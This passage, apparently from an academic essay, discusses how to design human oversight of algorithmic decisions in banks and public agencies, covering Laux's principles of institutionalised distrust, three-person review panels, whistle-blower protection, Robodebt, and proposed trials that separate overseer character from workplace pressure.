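In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful motives. Laux draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that citizens can trust democratic government partly because it builds in distrust, through elections, courts and the separation of powers. People can reasonably trust an official they could remove or take to court. Laux applies this idea mainly to public authorities, though a bank could adopt much of it.

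Laux separates overseers who can influence a decision before the organisation makes it, such as a loan officer with a score, from those who can only correct it later, such as an appeals body or an auditor. Both may lack competence or have bad incentives. Laux derives six principles for dealing with these problems:

- **Justification.** The organisation should show, with evidence where possible, that its overseers can do the job.
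- **Periodical mandates.** Auditors should rotate, so that they do not become dependent on the organisation they check.
- **Collective decisions.** Several people should decide together, because one of them may be biased or corrupt.
- **Limited powers.** No oversight body should be able to extend its own authority unchecked.
- **Justiciability and accountability.** People affected should be able to appeal and, in some cases, to sue.
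- **Transparency.** The organisation should disclose how oversight works and how well it performs.

Laux acknowledges that the principles address incentives more than competence. Rotation may reduce competence, because an auditor who has just learned how a bank's model works has to move on. Laux agrees with Green that authorities should test oversight before relying on it, but warns that a written justification can create an illusion of certainty where people disagree about what a fair outcome is.

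Collective decisions could improve results considerably. Laux notes that two people are usually too few to gain from pooling their judgements, and suggests adding a third. The overseer in the earlier example corrects 60 per cent of errors but wrongly overrides 4 per cent of correct outputs, which raises the number of errors in 1,000 outputs from 50 to 58. If three such people reviewed every file independently and the majority decided, they would correct about 65 per cent of errors and wrongly override only about 0.5 per cent of correct outputs. The number of errors would fall to about 22 without any of the three becoming more competent.

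A panel of three would take three times as much working time, so a bank would probably use it only for doubtful or contested files. It also depends on the three members making unrelated mistakes. If they all fear the same manager, they may confirm the same wrongful refusals that each would have confirmed alone. The bank would have to choose members with different managers, or at least keep their individual votes from a shared manager.

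### Why someone still has to object

A defender of character requirements can reply that all these institutions need people to run them. A panel does little good if nobody on it will dissent, and an appeals body does no good if its members always side with the department. Carney's rulings required someone willing to apply the law against the government's method. Levitina similarly makes the assessment of overseers part of the organisation's governance, because its procedures can't be much better than the people who carry them out.

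Laux could accept this and still deny that the organisation should look for virtuous people. An institution that distrusts its members tries to manage with a few objectors instead of expecting everyone to be one. How well that works depends on how many people can see the fault. Suppose 30 employees notice that a system treats seasonal workers wrongly, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is about 45 per cent. If protection from retaliation raises each person's chance to 10 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 96 per cent, even though nine out of ten still keep quiet. (Colleagues influence one another, so the real figures would be less tidy.)

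The same whistle-blower protection helps an applicant much less when only one officer reads her file, raising the chance that someone speaks up for her from 2 per cent to 10 per cent. Such protection is therefore a much better safeguard against system-wide faults than against a single wrong decision, for which the character of the officer handling the file matters more.

A second review can help with such single decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations require reasons for overrides and monitor them for bias, because some overseers in their experiment departed from a fair system to suit their own preferences. In a bank, a second reviewer could find that an officer overrides good scores mainly for applicants from one part of town. The reviewer should also see a sample of confirmed refusals. Both sides have reason to support this, because it limits the damage a prejudiced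 officer can do and gives a conscientious officer some evidence to show a manager who complains.

In Robodebt, staff raised concerns and a tribunal reviewed the debts, but the department could carry on as before. Staff should therefore be able to report concerns to someone outside the system's management who has the power to suspend it. Appeals bodies should publish their reasons, and an organisation that loses a case should have to either appeal or correct all similar cases. Under such rules, the department could not have repaid or cancelled a few debts in 2017 while still sending out letters based on the same calculation.

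### Separating the person from the workplace

None of this evidence shows how much of the result depends on the overseer and how much on the organisation. The JRC varied the software but not the incentives, and it measured people's preferences without changing them. In Poland and Australia, the organisational pressures are well documented, but no study compares different staff under the same pressures.

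A trial could vary both the overseer and the organisation. A bank might first identify officers who have reliably corrected errors even when it was inconvenient, and officers who have not. It would then randomly assign half of each group to work under targets for finished files, and give the other half enough time and a promise not to penalise honest overrides. Each officer's files would include wrongful refusals that are easy to notice but tedious to correct.

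Suppose the careful officers corrected 40 per cent of these refusals under targets and 85 per cent without them, while the others corrected 30 and 80 per cent. Removing the targets would then matter far more than choosing careful officers. Now suppose the careful officers corrected 80 per cent in both conditions, while the others corrected 30 per cent under targets and 80 per cent without them. Character would then matter only in a badly run bank. Selecting for it would help protect against bad management, although a badly run bank is probably the least likely to select for it.

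Such a trial would be expensive, because detecting a difference in how targets affect the two groups takes roughly four times as many officers as detecting an average effect of the same size. The bank also could not randomly assign character, so the careful officers might differ from the others in experience or confidence too. It could randomly assign training in moral judgement, which would at least test whether training makes people more resistant to pressure.

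Large organisations could learn something about this at lower cost from staff transfers. If an officer who rarely corrected errors moves to another branch and starts correcting them as often as the new colleagues do, the branch probably explains the change. If the officer's behaviour stays the same, it probably depends more on the person than on the branch. Officers do not move at random, so the comparison would need many transfers and some information about why they happened. Poland's job centres, in almost 350 towns and cities, all used the same profiling system for five years and would have been a good place to try this comparison.
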